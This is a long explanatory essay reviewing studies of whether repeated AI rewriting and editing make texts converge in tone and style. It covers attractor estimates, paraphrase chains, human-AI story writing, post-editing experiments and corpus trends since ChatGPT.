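An attractor is a level of some property toward which repeated rewriting leads from many starting points. To find one, Perez and colleagues plotted each chain's final value against its initial value and fitted a straight line:

final = I + s × initial

The slope s is the fraction of the initial differences that survives, on average. The paper defines the attractor's strength as 1 − s. The attractor's position is where the line crosses final = initial, because a text that starts there should also end there. Solving x = I + sx, where I is the line's intercept, gives x = I/(1 − s).

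Suppose that over 50 rounds Nora's page goes from 4 contractions per 100 words to 2.5, and Felix's goes from 1 to 1.75. The gap between them shrinks from 3 to 0.75, so s = 0.25 and the strength is 0.75. The intercept I is 2.5 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.5, which puts the attractor at 1.5/0.75 = 2. This is the same rule, x(t+1) = m + a(x(t) − m), applied to the whole chain as a single pass, where m is the attractor's position and a is the slope. Another 50 rounds should leave a sixteenth of the original gap.

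That last step is an extrapolation, and it fails if the texts have already settled. Suppose Nora's page settles at 3 contractions and Felix's stays at 1, because the model has a different target for each. The line through these points has a slope of two thirds and puts the attractor at 1, so the method predicts that Nora's page will keep falling toward 1, even though it has stopped at 3. Perez and colleagues checked their method by comparing attractors estimated from the first 10 rounds with the texts after 50. The texts had moved in the predicted direction, but the researchers judged the match by eye.

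The slope also isn't a measure of spread. For a fitted line,

variance of final values = s² × variance of initial values + variance around the line

The first term is what remains of the original differences, and the second is variation that the initial values don't predict. If s = 0, the starting value has no effect on average, but the final texts could still vary as much as the originals did. This matters for the two Llama models because their texts split into two clusters of positivity. If a line puts the attractor between two clusters, few texts will be near it.

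### What made the pull stronger

Every combination of model, instruction and property had a slope that implies an attractor. This criterion is easy to meet, since any slope between −1 and 1 qualifies, and a person rephrasing the same texts would probably meet it too. The differences in the attractors' strength are more informative.

The instruction had a large effect on attractor strength, which was between 0.22 and 0.42 higher for continuing a text than for rephrasing it (95% credible interval). Taking inspiration from a text fell in between. Because these tasks differ in many ways, Perez and colleagues also gave Llama 3 8B a single task and varied only how much it could change the text, from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom led to stronger attractors for every property except length. With rephrasing, the original range of positivity mostly remained after all 50 rounds.

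Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and its values quickly collapsed to near zero. Developers train models to avoid rude language, and a text can't be less than 0% likely to be rude, so the texts end up with nearly the same score. This is convergence, but toxicity scores capture little of what distinguishes two polite writers. Length had the weakest attractors on average. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortened texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them.

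GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B had weaker attractors than three of the other four models. But six models from 2023 and 2024 are too few to establish that better models preserve more of a text, and stronger models have since replaced them all. In a comparison of two models before and after preference tuning, tuning seemed to strengthen the attractor for toxicity and weaken the one for difficulty, so it doesn't have to make texts more alike in every respect.

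Mixing models didn't remove the attractors. When a chain used both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the attractor was often, but not always, between the ones each model produced alone.

### One round against fifty

Perez and colleagues tested whether later rounds add anything by comparing each property's distribution after the first round with its distribution after every later round. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and calculates how likely chance is to produce a gap that large. In most cases, the difference from the first round became clearer as the chain went on. Difficulty, for example, could change little in the first rewrite and then change dramatically over the following rounds.

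The ranking of models could change too. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one round, but by the ninth round Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's.

Later rounds mattered less for rephrasing, the task closest to editing. The test also can't distinguish convergence from shift. It treats the 100 chains for each model and task as independent, but they come from only 20 starting texts, so the p-values are probably too small.

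### A hundred rounds with a newer model

In a more recent experiment, the starting texts had only a faint lasting effect on one property and a much clearer one on another. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) used Gemini 3.0 Flash to run 100 chains of 100 rounds from each text. In each round, the model was told to share "the important parts" of the text with the next AI agent, which is closer to summarizing than to polishing. In one of the paper's studies, a 195-word news article shrank to about 50 words.

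For another study, the researchers wrote ten short texts with the same facts about artificial sweeteners. The most cautious text described its claims as speculative, and the most assertive presented them as a "biological certainty". The texts' assertiveness scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, initially spanned 4.81 points. After 100 rounds, the average scores spanned 0.60 points and were all close to 4.4. The cautious texts had become more assertive, and the assertive ones less so. The gap between the more assertive half and the more cautious half fell from 3.06 points to 0.25, about 8% of its original size.

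Ghafouri and Ferrara report that the variance fell by 98.5%, but they measured it between averages of 100 chains, and averaging removes most of the randomness. Their effect size for the remaining gap (d = 0.45) implies that single texts still had a standard deviation of about 0.56. Across single texts, the variance fell by roughly 86% or 90%. That is still a large drop, and some of the remaining variation may be scoring error.

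The design also made the texts likely to end up alike, because all ten contained the same facts. A model that kept those facts and dropped both "speculative" and "certainty" would produce nearly the same text from each. The facts of Nora's and Felix's holidays differ, and neither of them asked for the important parts.

The results for emotion were less clear. Five versions of a social media post announced the same career change with increasing intensity, which a model rated on a scale of 1 to 7.

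| Version | Intensity at the start | After 100 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Low | 3.16 | 1.83 |
| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| High | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| Very high | 6.75 | 3.65 |

Every version became less intense and the range of intensity shrank from 4.45 to 2.59, but the posts still differed. The second most intense post ended up below the second least intense one. Each figure is an average over 100 chains, so chance is unlikely to explain this. The starting text clearly still affected the result, through something in its wording or structure as well as its initial intensity.

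A straight line describes the five averages badly. Fitting the line Perez and colleagues use gives a slope of 0.46 and an attractor at about 0.5, which is below the scale's minimum of 1.

In another study, Ghafouri and Ferrara used posts that expressed different emotions. After 100 rounds, 96% of the anxious posts still read as anxious, but only 4% of the disgusted posts still read as disgusted. The researchers then asked the model to share the result with a human reader. After that one request, the share of anxious posts that still read as anxious fell to 27%, a much larger drop than the previous 100 rounds had caused.

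### Whether the starting text must eventually stop mattering

There is a mathematical reason to expect the influence of the starting text to fade. When a model sees only the latest version of a text, repeated editing is a Markov chain, a process in which each step depends only on the current state. Geng and colleagues point out that if two starting points go through the same random process, no step can increase the statistical difference between the texts they lead to. So the friend guessing between Nora and Felix will, on average, do no better with later versions than with earlier ones.

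But the friend's accuracy may stay above chance, because a chain can contain several separate groups of texts and never leave a group once it enters one. If a faithful model never turns a page about sailing into one about chess, the subject will survive any number of rounds. The same could be true of style if the model treats a chatty memoir and a formal one as different kinds of text. Geng and colleagues note that texts aren't guaranteed to reach the same end point, and that repeated rewriting can increase or reduce variety, depending on the settings and the starting sentence.

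There is some evidence that meaning persists in this way. In the paraphrasing experiment where texts alternated between two wordings, Wang and colleagues found that similarity to the original dropped in the first round and then, for most models, stayed roughly level.

People also converge over many rounds. According to *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, when people learn a mathematical relationship from one another's examples, they drift toward a few preferred forms, such as a rising straight line, whatever the first person saw. None of the experiments on repeated rewriting described here had people rewrite the same texts for comparison.

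### Tracing a paraphrase to its source

In *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether a text's style still reveals its source. The title refers to the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same after every plank has been replaced. They used seven collections, including news, Yelp reviews, Reddit posts and scientific abstracts. Each contained texts from six language models and from human writers, who were grouped as a single source. The models wrote their texts by continuing the first 30 words of the human ones, so the subjects matched.

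The researchers trained classifiers on half the texts to identify each text's source, then had four programs paraphrase the other half three times in succession. ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2 are general language models, while Dipper and Pegasus are specialized paraphrasers. The table gives the best classifier's F1 scores, averaged over the collections. Guessing would score about 0.14.

| Paraphraser | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
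| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Dipper | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Pegasus | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

ChatGPT's first paraphrase removed 70% of the classifier's lead over guessing, and each of the next two removed about 3%. After three rounds, the classifier still identified the source somewhat better than guessing would. Newer models can also cause a large loss in one pass, since *Voice Under Revision* could match few rewrites by 2026 models to their originals.

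When ChatGPT had paraphrased a text, the classifier usually identified ChatGPT as the source. If you count ChatGPT as the right answer, the average score after one round was only about 7% below the score on the originals. In the news collection, it then stayed level (0.65, 0.65 and 0.66). The classifier's mistakes were more scattered for paraphrases by Dipper and Pegasus. This suggests that ChatGPT moved texts from different sources toward its own style.

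The classifier's result doesn't prove that the texts converged, because it had to assign each text to one of seven sources and was trained only on unparaphrased texts. The texts could all move into the region it labels "ChatGPT" and still be some distance apart. As with the classifiers that Sourati and colleagues used to predict writers' traits, one trained on the paraphrases might have recovered some of the lost differences.

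The larger problem for this question is that the experiment put all human writers in one category. It can therefore show that human texts in general became harder to recognize, but not that one person's texts became harder to tell from another's. Much of the average drop may also come from texts written by models. Tripto and colleagues report that human texts kept their style fairly well, whereas texts by PaLM 2 and one of the other models changed a lot.

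They also conclude that paraphrasing changes style much more than content. That is plausible, but they compared distances in a set of style features with distances in an embedding for meaning, and the two scales have no common unit. A safer finding is that informal writing, such as reviews and Reddit posts, lost more of its style than news and abstracts did. Informal styles vary more to begin with, so they have more variation to lose.

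### Small losses that add up

Even when each rewrite stays close to the last, the text can end up far from the original. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed, Geng and colleagues had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver is fined after a load of slabs falls off and wrecks a passing car. In the tenth version translated back from Thai, a bus is fined instead. In the hundredth, there has been an explosion, and a small car is awarded $50,000 after hitting a rock.

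Translation through French did much less damage, and translation isn't editing. But the researchers also had models rephrase 30 news articles 100 times, with an instruction to keep the full meaning. The wording quickly moved away from the originals, while factual accuracy declined more steadily and hadn't clearly leveled off by the end.

Two restrictions reduced the losses, though Mohamed and colleagues tested them only on translation. A more tightly worded prompt preserved more of the facts and the wording. At a temperature close to zero, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady, whereas at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. This fits the finding that texts move less strongly toward an attractor when the model has less room to change them. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the size of the losses is probably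 out of date.

However, restricting each edit may not be enough. *A unified evaluation framework for revising inappropriate arguments with edit-level guidance* describes a model trained to make arguments more appropriate through a series of small edits. Over 11 rounds, the average similarity in meaning between an edited passage and its replacement fell by only 0.044, but the similarity between the whole argument and the original fell by 0.243.

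### From chains of models to a writer's drafts

These experiments make it likely that repeated rewriting can erase differences in tone, particularly in rudeness and extreme certainty. They are much weaker evidence about personal style. Of the four properties that Perez and colleagues tracked, only reading difficulty comes close to being a measure of style. Tripto and colleagues measured style, but not for individual people.

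The three tasks also differ from polishing. Rephrasing is the closest, and it had the weakest attractors, although a request to fix only errors would be even more restrictive. Few people would have a page polished 50 or 100 times, so the first three rounds matter most in practice. The best evidence on style suggests that the first of these does most of the damage.

The chains also leave out the author. After the first round, a model in a chain has no access to the original draft, so it can restore what was lost only by chance. Nora still has her draft, or at least remembers how she writes, and can put things back.

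Even partial restoration could change the outcome. Take the editor that moves every page halfway to 2 contractions per 100 words. If nobody intervenes, the gap of 3 between Nora and Felix shrinks toward zero. Now suppose that after each pass, both of them move their pages halfway back to their original rates. After one round Nora is at 3.5 and Felix at 1.25. After many rounds they settle at about 3.3 and 1.3, and the gap never falls below 2. In general, if the editor leaves a fraction a of the distance to its target and each writer then restores a fraction r of the distance to the draft, the share of the original gap that survives indefinitely is

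r/(1 − a(1 − r))

Suppose each round of AI editing removes half of the remaining difference between writers' texts (a = 0.5), and the writers then restore half of the difference lost so far (r = 0.5). After many rounds, two thirds of the original difference remains. If they restore only a tenth (r = 0.1), 18% remains. Any steady restoration preserves some of the difference between writers, but only if people notice what the model has changed and care enough to undo it.

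## What people restore when they plan, revise or edit around the model

Two experiments from 2026 measured how much variety and personal style people restore when they do part of the work. In one, people took single roles in a story-writing process that GPT-4 Turbo otherwise ran by itself. The final stories varied most when people revised them, and nearly as much when people only wrote the plans. In the other, people edited a model's drafts of letters and speeches until they were satisfied with how the drafts sounded, but the results were still closer to the model's writing than to their own, as measured by a style embedding.

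Both experiments show what people add to a text that a model has at least partly written. Neither had people repair their own drafts after a polish, as Nora would if she restored her contractions.

### Stories passed from hand to hand

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) split the writing of a short story into six stages: a plan, a draft, a review, a revision, and then another review and revision. A different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo handled each stage, with access to the writing prompt and the latest material but no earlier versions. The goal at every stage was to make the story as creative as possible, so a reviser was free to change the plot.

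The study had six conditions. People did everything in one, and the model did everything in another. In the other four, people took one role (planner, writer, reviewer or reviser) and the model did the rest. Planners and writers had one turn per story, while reviewers and revisers had two.

Li and colleagues dropped 40 of the 467 texts they collected, mostly because the writer seemed to have used AI or pasted the text in. Several people had submitted nearly the same story about a dragon and a world without pain. That left 427 texts from 333 people. Because these included up to three versions of each story, there were only 153 different stories, or about 25 per condition.

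The researchers measured each story's diversity as 1 minus its average similarity to the other stories written from the same prompt, in the same condition and at the same stage. They calculated similarity with one of OpenAI's general embeddings, which mainly reflects meaning.

### Why AI revision didn't make the AI stories more alike

Diversity averaged 0.53 for the all-human stories and 0.19 for the all-AI ones. Two of the AI stories, for example, have the same plot, in which a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter. They differ mainly in how they set up his background.

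But the difference narrowed during revision. From the draft to the second revision, the AI stories' diversity rose by 0.024 (95% confidence interval 0.017 to 0.030), while the human stories' diversity fell by 0.11 (0.07 to 0.16).

If every AI pass made texts more alike, the AI stories should have lost diversity. The rise is small, but it counts against the idea that convergence simply accumulates with each round. It's still compatible with a pull towards a shared target, because the model had planned and drafted these stories itself and they had little convergence left to undergo. Suppose we add some randomness to the rule for repeated editing:

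x(t+1) = m + a(x(t) − m) + e

Here e is a random shift with variance σ², different for each text and each round. If the texts' variance is V before a pass, it is a²V + σ² afterwards, and over many passes it settles at σ²/(1 − a²). With a = 0.5 and σ² = 3, that level is 4. A varied group of texts that starts with a variance of 10 becomes more alike, with its variance falling to 5.5 after one pass and 4.4 after two. The same editor makes a near-identical group that starts at 1 more varied, raising its variance to 3.25 and then 3.8.

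The results from the mixed conditions are broadly consistent with this. The model's revisions made stories that people had planned or drafted less diverse, but made its own stories slightly more diverse.

The drop in the all-human stories is useful because most studies of AI editing don't test what human editors would do to the same kind of text. People revising other people's stories removed roughly a fifth of the stories' diversity. When GPT-4 Turbo twice revised drafts that people had written, diversity also fell by about a fifth, from about 0.35 to 0.28. The drafts weren't equivalent, since the people in that condition had worked from the model's plans, but there's no sign here that the model removed a much larger share than people did.

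Losing diversity isn't always bad. One human draft had strayed from its prompt into a story about a young man sleeping on a bench. The next person reinterpreted the scene as an AI waking into consciousness, which brought the story back to the prompt, and its average creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75 out of 7.

### What the embedding can't tell us

A rise of 0.024, measured with an embedding for meaning, need not reflect any new ideas. Li and colleagues had another model, Grok 4.6, label each change that people and GPT-4 Turbo made in the all-human and all-AI conditions. Paraphrase made up 44% of the AI's changes, such as replacing "rendering her unseen" with "shielding her from the eyes" in one story. People more often removed parts of the story (14% of their changes) or turned them into something else (8%). Paraphrase can shift an embedding without changing the plot, so the researchers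 think the rise mostly reflects changes in wording.

For the study of style, however, the wording matters. This measure can't distinguish between AI stories that became slightly more varied in wording and stories that the model rewrote in the same ornate manner, but whose embeddings became less similar for other reasons.

GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model, and the researchers ran it with the same random seed throughout and a fairly low temperature of 0.5. When they raised the temperature to 1 and changed the seed each time, its stories became more diverse but were still less diverse than people's at every stage. Giving each copy of the model a different persona had a similar effect.

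Newer models have the same weakness in their plots. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with stories Reddit users had written from the same 44 prompts. The paper used an automated measure to rate which of two stories was closer in plot to a third, and repeated this for many sets of stories. When the third story and one of the two were by different people, those two were rated closer only 31% of the time. When both were by the same model, the figure was usually 80% to 90%. The experiment didn't include revision, so it doesn't show whether newer models' stories would also drift apart slightly over several rounds.

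In an earlier experiment, AI working alone showed the opposite trend. Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) passed stories through a grid of 25 places for 25 rounds, with a new contributor in every place each round (*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*). Each contributor picked a story from a neighboring place and elaborated on it. Diversity fell by 0.034 in the grid with only GPT-4o. It rose by 0.098 in a grid where half the contributors were human, which ended up the most diverse.

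Those results are hard to compare with the newer ones. Every grid began with the same story about John, who can't find his key because his cat is playing with it. People tended to keep John, the cat and the key, while GPT-4o replaced them with dreams and the cosmos, so the all-human grid was the least diverse overall. Contributors also chose which story to continue, and if many of them choose the same one, the stories will become more alike even if nobody's rewriting makes them so.

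### Where one person made the most difference

The table lists the results of the story experiment in order of diversity. The rows for the four mixed conditions give figures for the final versions, and the top and bottom rows give overall averages.

| Who did what | Diversity | Change from draft to final version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model did everything | 0.19 | +0.024 |
| Person reviewed | 0.214 | about +0.02 |
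| Person wrote the draft | 0.278 | −0.076 |
| Person planned | 0.358 | −0.04 |
| Person revised | 0.401 | +0.23 |
| People did everything | 0.53 | −0.11 |

(One sentence in the paper attributes the 0.401 to reviewers, but the other results make it clear that the figure belongs to revisers.)

Human reviewers made almost no difference. They could only give advice, and Li and colleagues report that revisers mostly took little of it. Human revisers had the largest effect, but they had two turns while human planners had one, and no model rewrote the story after the revisers' second turn. The difference between human revisers and human planners fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

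The first drafts scored about 0.40 for diversity when a person had planned the story and 0.35 when a person had written it from the model's plan, a difference that could easily be chance. After two AI revisions, the stories people had planned were clearly more diverse. The researchers suggest that the model treats a plan as a guideline and keeps most of its elements. If so, each plan may give its story a separate target, which would keep further revisions from making the stories more alike.

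The planners' estimated lead grew from 0.03 to 0.05 in the first revision and to 0.08 in the second. A simpler explanation for the lead is that the model makes stories more alike mainly the first time it works on them, and it had already written the drafts of the planned stories. That could explain why the lead grew in the first revision, but not why it kept growing in the second.

Li and colleagues conclude that drafting is the least valuable role for a person, but that result depends on letting the model revise the draft twice. If the process had stopped at the draft, diversity would have been about 0.35, almost the same as in the final versions of the planned stories, and a person would have written every sentence. For someone who wants help with ideas but cares about voice, having the model plan and then writing the text alone looks much better than its place in this ranking.

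The researchers also weigh diversity against creativity. Raters gave the all-AI stories an average of 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human ones 4.35. Stories that people revised averaged 4.54, and the researchers recommend planning instead, to gain diversity without losing creativity. But none of the mixed conditions differed significantly from the all-AI one in creativity. With so few stories in each, the experiment could have missed a real loss.

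### Editing a model's draft until it sounds right

The stories had a different contributor at each stage, so nobody was trying to preserve one person's voice. Baumler and colleagues directly tested whether people could preserve their own voice in their post-editing experiment. Each of the 81 people chose six kinds of personal text, such as a eulogy, a thank-you letter or wedding vows. They wrote two unaided. For each of the other four, they listed details, such as where the couple met, and OpenAI's o4-mini turned the list into a draft of about 150 words. They then edited each draft for at least two minutes to make it sound like them.

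The table gives the main results as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a small correction for sample size. It uses two style embeddings, LUAR and Wegmann's model.

| Comparison | LUAR | Wegmann's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much closer editing brought the text to the writer's unaided style | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| How much closer the edited text was to the writer's unaided style than to the model's (negative means further) | −1.43 | −2.30 |
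| How much more alike different people's edited texts were than their unaided texts | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| How much more alike different people's edited texts were than the model's drafts (negative means less) | −0.69 | −0.66 |

People moved the drafts towards their own style, but the edited drafts were still closer to the model's. On texts for which the writers considered style most important, editing raised the average LUAR similarity to their unaided writing from about 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered the similarity to the model's writing from 0.73 to 0.69. The gap between the two similarities narrowed by about two fifths, from 0.22 to 0.13.

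The edited and unaided texts were for different tasks, which Baumler and colleagues acknowledge may have made people's success look smaller than it was.

People's edited texts resembled their own unaided style more than other people's (g = 0.56), so they weren't just making the drafts sound generally more human. But each person's edited texts were more like other people's edited texts than like that person's unaided writing (g = 1.14).

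These two results are consistent if people make different changes but leave much the same parts alone. Nora might add contractions and Felix might change "cozy" to "comfortable", as one participant did, but if both keep the model's sentence patterns, their letters will still have a lot in common.

Editing therefore made the writers' texts more varied, but still less varied than unaided writing. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining difference, 1.33 to 1.51, is probably too narrow because the pairs overlap, but it would have to be much wider to include zero.

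*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger set of editing records, covering 869 sessions in which people with relevant expertise revised the abstracts of 45 computer science papers. Each paper had its original abstract and an AI version. The AI versions made it clearer who does what in each sentence but connected sentences less well. These differences remained after an average of about 270 small edits per session. The editors were working on other people's papers and had no reason to make the abstracts sound like themselves, so the result is evidence that a model's writing patterns remain after ordinary editing, but it doesn't show that people can't remove them.

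### Why writers and the embedding disagreed

Participants in the post-editing experiment also rated how well each text captured their style, and they scored their edited texts almost exactly as highly as their unaided ones (g = 0.01, confidence interval −0.17 to 0.19). But LUAR measured a large difference between the two.

One explanation is that writers overlook traces of the model. They did catch some of the best-known ones. The edited texts had five times as many contractions as the drafts, and people removed 23% of the em dashes. But they mostly left words such as "exploring", "guiding" and "understanding". Each of these appeared between 20 and 50 times in the model's texts and at most once in the unaided ones. The model's texts contained about three times as many words, which explains only part of the difference. People had a chance to edit 15 to 30 instances of each word and removed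 two.

Baumler and colleagues suggest that people rely on folk theories about which words and punctuation marks reveal that a model wrote a text. The study of abstracts offers some support. When editors with at least a master's degree knew that a model had written the abstract, the share of their edits that restructured the text fell by 16 percentage points, and the share that substituted wording rose by 19. Swapping words does little to change habits such as how sentences begin or how long they are. Experience may help, since *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports that people with doctorates edited AI-written abstracts substantially more, the reverse of the average pattern.

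The other explanation is that the embedding counts features that writers don't care about. One participant added two lines to a birthday message, and the new lines contained the typo "anotjer" and two commas with no space after them. The message's LUAR similarity to that person's unaided writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80, then dropped to 0.70 when the researchers corrected the typing. This participant never put a space after a comma in the unaided texts, so the habit is strong evidence of who wrote the message, but few people would say that missing spaces make a message sound like them.

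Another participant changed the opening of some wedding vows from "My love" to "My soon to be husband", and praise for the partner's "quick wit" to praise for their "love". The LUAR similarity fell slightly and the AI detector's score didn't change, though these may have been the edits that mattered to the person making the vows.

In the University of Maryland's *When AI Writes for You, Can It Still Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler cautions researchers not to imply that a model knows what people sound like better than they do. That warning seems right for individual texts, but it's a weaker objection to the finding that the edited texts were more alike, because a hundred letters can share a habit that none of their writers would notice or mind.

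Each explanation could be true of some features. People may also have overrated how closely their edited versions matched their own style. They rated the model's draft too, and the edited version may have seemed closer to their style by comparison. The researchers had also told them that a bonus depended on keeping their style consistent throughout the study (everyone received it), which gave them a reason to report that their style was consistent.

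People don't always approve of the result. Several participants in *TombWriter* (2026), a study of a tool for writing stories with AI, said the text felt like theirs but didn't sound like them.

Asking people who know the writer would help, and Baumler and colleagues suggest studying the eventual readers in future work. Strangers are a poor substitute because they don't know how the writer usually sounds. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers detected AI-altered posts at close to chance, and how much the model had changed a post made no difference. Readers flagged 44.6% of posts as AI when the prompt told the model not to sound like AI, compared with 38.7% when it just asked the model to refine the text.

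### Starting from your own plan or from the model's draft

Of the two main experiments, the story experiment found that a human plan preserved roughly half of the difference in diversity between all-human and all-AI stories. People in the post-editing experiment also began with a plan, but it didn't carry their individual style into the model's drafts. Drafts from one person's lists were no more alike in style than drafts from different people's lists (p = 0.70).

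This is probably because a plan contains ideas but very little prose. The story experiment measured meaning, which a plan can determine, while the post-editing experiment measured style, which the model supplied. Jo and Raghavan's experiment on rewards for originality fits this explanation. Participants brainstormed without the model and got access to it only when they started writing, yet their product pitches still converged in style.

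The best direct comparison of plans with full drafts is *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 1,501 people in the UK each responded to political proposals with a rating from 0 to 100, bullet points and a full paragraph. One of three models then wrote a paragraph from just one of these, and the person could edit it. Separate readers judged the writers on qualities such as confidence, clarity and anger. The table shows how far AI assistance moved those judgments, averaged over 20 scales, each from 0 to 100.

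| What the model received | Average change in readers' judgments |
| --- | --- |
| Only a rating | 10.5 |
| Bullet points | 10.2 |
| Full paragraph, with a request to improve it | 6.0 |
| Full paragraph, with a request to rewrite it | 4.8 |

Bullet points preserved hardly more of the impression a writer makes than a bare number did. A full paragraph roughly halved the change in that impression. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o had similar effects.

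These figures measure shift, but the readers' judgments also converged, varying significantly less with AI assistance on 22 of the study's 29 qualities. Writers who seemed unconfident in their own paragraphs gained about 18 points of perceived confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained fewer than 3. The standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5. Röttger and colleagues pool all the kinds of input in this result, so it doesn't show whether starting from a full paragraph also reduces convergence.

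Thinking before consulting a model can help people keep their own ideas. In *Timing Matters* (2025), 60 people came up with supporting ideas, using a model either from the start or only after thinking on their own. The ideas of those who used it from the start overlapped more with the model's (an average score of 0.90, against 0.65 for those who thought first). But the diversity of people's ideas didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

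Together, these experiments suggest that Nora would keep more of her voice by writing the first draft herself than by giving a model a list of points, and that she should make the last changes. This is an inference from different tasks and measures, because none of the experiments compared the same people's style under both approaches.

A final turn also helps only if people use it. Röttger and colleagues asked writers to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but the writers changed only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of those changes were minor. Warning another group that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme didn't lead them to edit more. Writers in the main study preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. People may take more care over wedding vows than over an opinion written for a researcher, but Baumler and colleagues can't show how many would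 leave the model's draft alone, because they excluded anyone who never edited one.

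## Whether published writing and unaided writing have become more alike

Suppose a researcher finds that the stories on a website have become more alike since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Language models could be responsible in at least three ways:

- People are posting more stories that a model wrote.
- People still write their own stories, but more of them have a model edit the text.
- People have picked up the models' habits and now write that way without help.

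Only the last would mean that writers like Nora and Felix had themselves changed. Or AI may have nothing to do with it, for instance if different people have started posting.

### Stories, local news and abstracts since 2018

Sourati and colleagues tested whether published texts had become more alike before running their rewriting experiments. They collected 318,490 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 379,583 articles from the local news site Patch, and 80,238 computer science abstracts from arXiv. All three collections start in January 2018. The Reddit and arXiv texts run to November 2024, and the Patch articles end a year earlier.

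The researchers estimated how many of each month's texts were AI-written using Binoculars, a detector that looks for unusually predictable prose. In tests, it caught more than 95% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human ones. Nobody has systematically tested it on texts that mix human and AI writing, so it may miss many human drafts that a model has polished.

To track spread, they calculated the variance of five features across each month's texts and averaged the results. The features were the ones behind the complexity score in their rewriting experiments, so they mostly measure how much a text repeats its words. They then fitted this model:

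variance = b₀ + b₁ × time + b₂ × onset + b₃ × time since release

Onset is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards, so b₂ measures a sudden jump. Time since release stays at 0 until the release, so b₃ measures how much the slope changed.

| | Slope before release (b₁) | Sudden jump (b₂) | Change in slope (b₃) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | −0.0002 (p = 0.11) | +0.42 (p = 0.10) | −0.0021 (p < 0.001) |
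| Patch | +0.0003 (p = 0.001) | −1.41 (p < 0.001) | −0.0022 (p = 0.049) |
| arXiv | −0.0008 (p < 0.001) | −0.04 (p = 0.70) | −0.0014 (p < 0.001) |

The arXiv abstracts were already becoming less varied before ChatGPT, but the decline then became nearly three times as steep. The clearest change was in the Reddit stories, whose variety was nearly steady before ChatGPT and declined afterward. On Patch, most of the change was a sudden drop, which would be odd if ChatGPT caused it, because contributors would have had to adopt it almost at once. A change in who wrote for the site or how it formatted articles could more easily explain the drop.

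Sourati and colleagues also ran Granger tests, which check whether one series helps predict another. The test first predicts each month's variance from the variance in earlier months, then adds the share of AI-written texts in those earlier months. A significant result means adding the AI share improved the prediction by more than chance would. It doesn't show that AI use caused the change. Sunscreen sales probably help predict next month's cases of sunburn, but only because both depend on the weather.

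AI use significantly predicted variance on arXiv (p = 0.036) and Reddit (p = 0.002), but not on Patch (p = 0.11). The Patch result is weak evidence that AI had no effect there. The Patch and Reddit tests both used 20 months of history for both series, but this left the Patch test with only 8 degrees of freedom (roughly, data points left over after fitting the model), compared with 21 for Reddit, so the Patch test could easily have missed a real effect.

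Sourati and colleagues suggest that the test needed a long history for Reddit because people adopted AI slowly. But slow adoption would make the share of AI-written stories grow slowly, not delay the effect of that share. A story written by a model changes the variance in the month when someone posts it, and this test used only earlier months. A delayed effect would fit better with people gradually imitating AI prose, though any other trend over the same two years might also produce it.

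More AI-written text doesn't have to reduce variance at all. If models write a fraction p of the texts, the variance of the whole collection is

(1 − p)V_H + pV_M + p(1 − p)D²

where V_H and V_M are the variances of the human and model texts, and D is the difference between their averages. Suppose contraction rates have a variance of 1 among human pages and 0.25 among model pages, and the averages are 2 apart. When models write 20% of the pages, the total variance rises to 1.49, because the collection now contains two distinct groups. It doesn't fall below 1 until models write more than 81%. A fall in variance while AI-written texts are still a minority is therefore more likely if their average is close to the human one, or if the remaining texts have changed too.

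A useful check would be to remove the texts that the Binoculars detector flagged and see whether variance still fell among the rest. This still wouldn't separate AI-edited texts from unaided ones, since the detector may flag neither. Sourati and colleagues speculate that journalists might absorb AI style without using AI, but they can't test this with their data.

### Forty-four years of conference papers

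*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the full text of 14,262 papers from the 1982 to 2026 editions of CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. Authors submit their papers about eight months before the conference, so CHI 2024 was the first edition whose authors could have used ChatGPT. The table compares the 2021–2023 editions with the 2024–2026 editions.

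| Measure | 2021–2023 | 2024–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average word length (characters) | 5.36 | 5.63 |
| Words of seven or more characters | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Vocabulary diversity (MTLD) | 91.4 | 108.6 |
| Flesch reading ease (lower is harder) | 29.4 | 22.3 |
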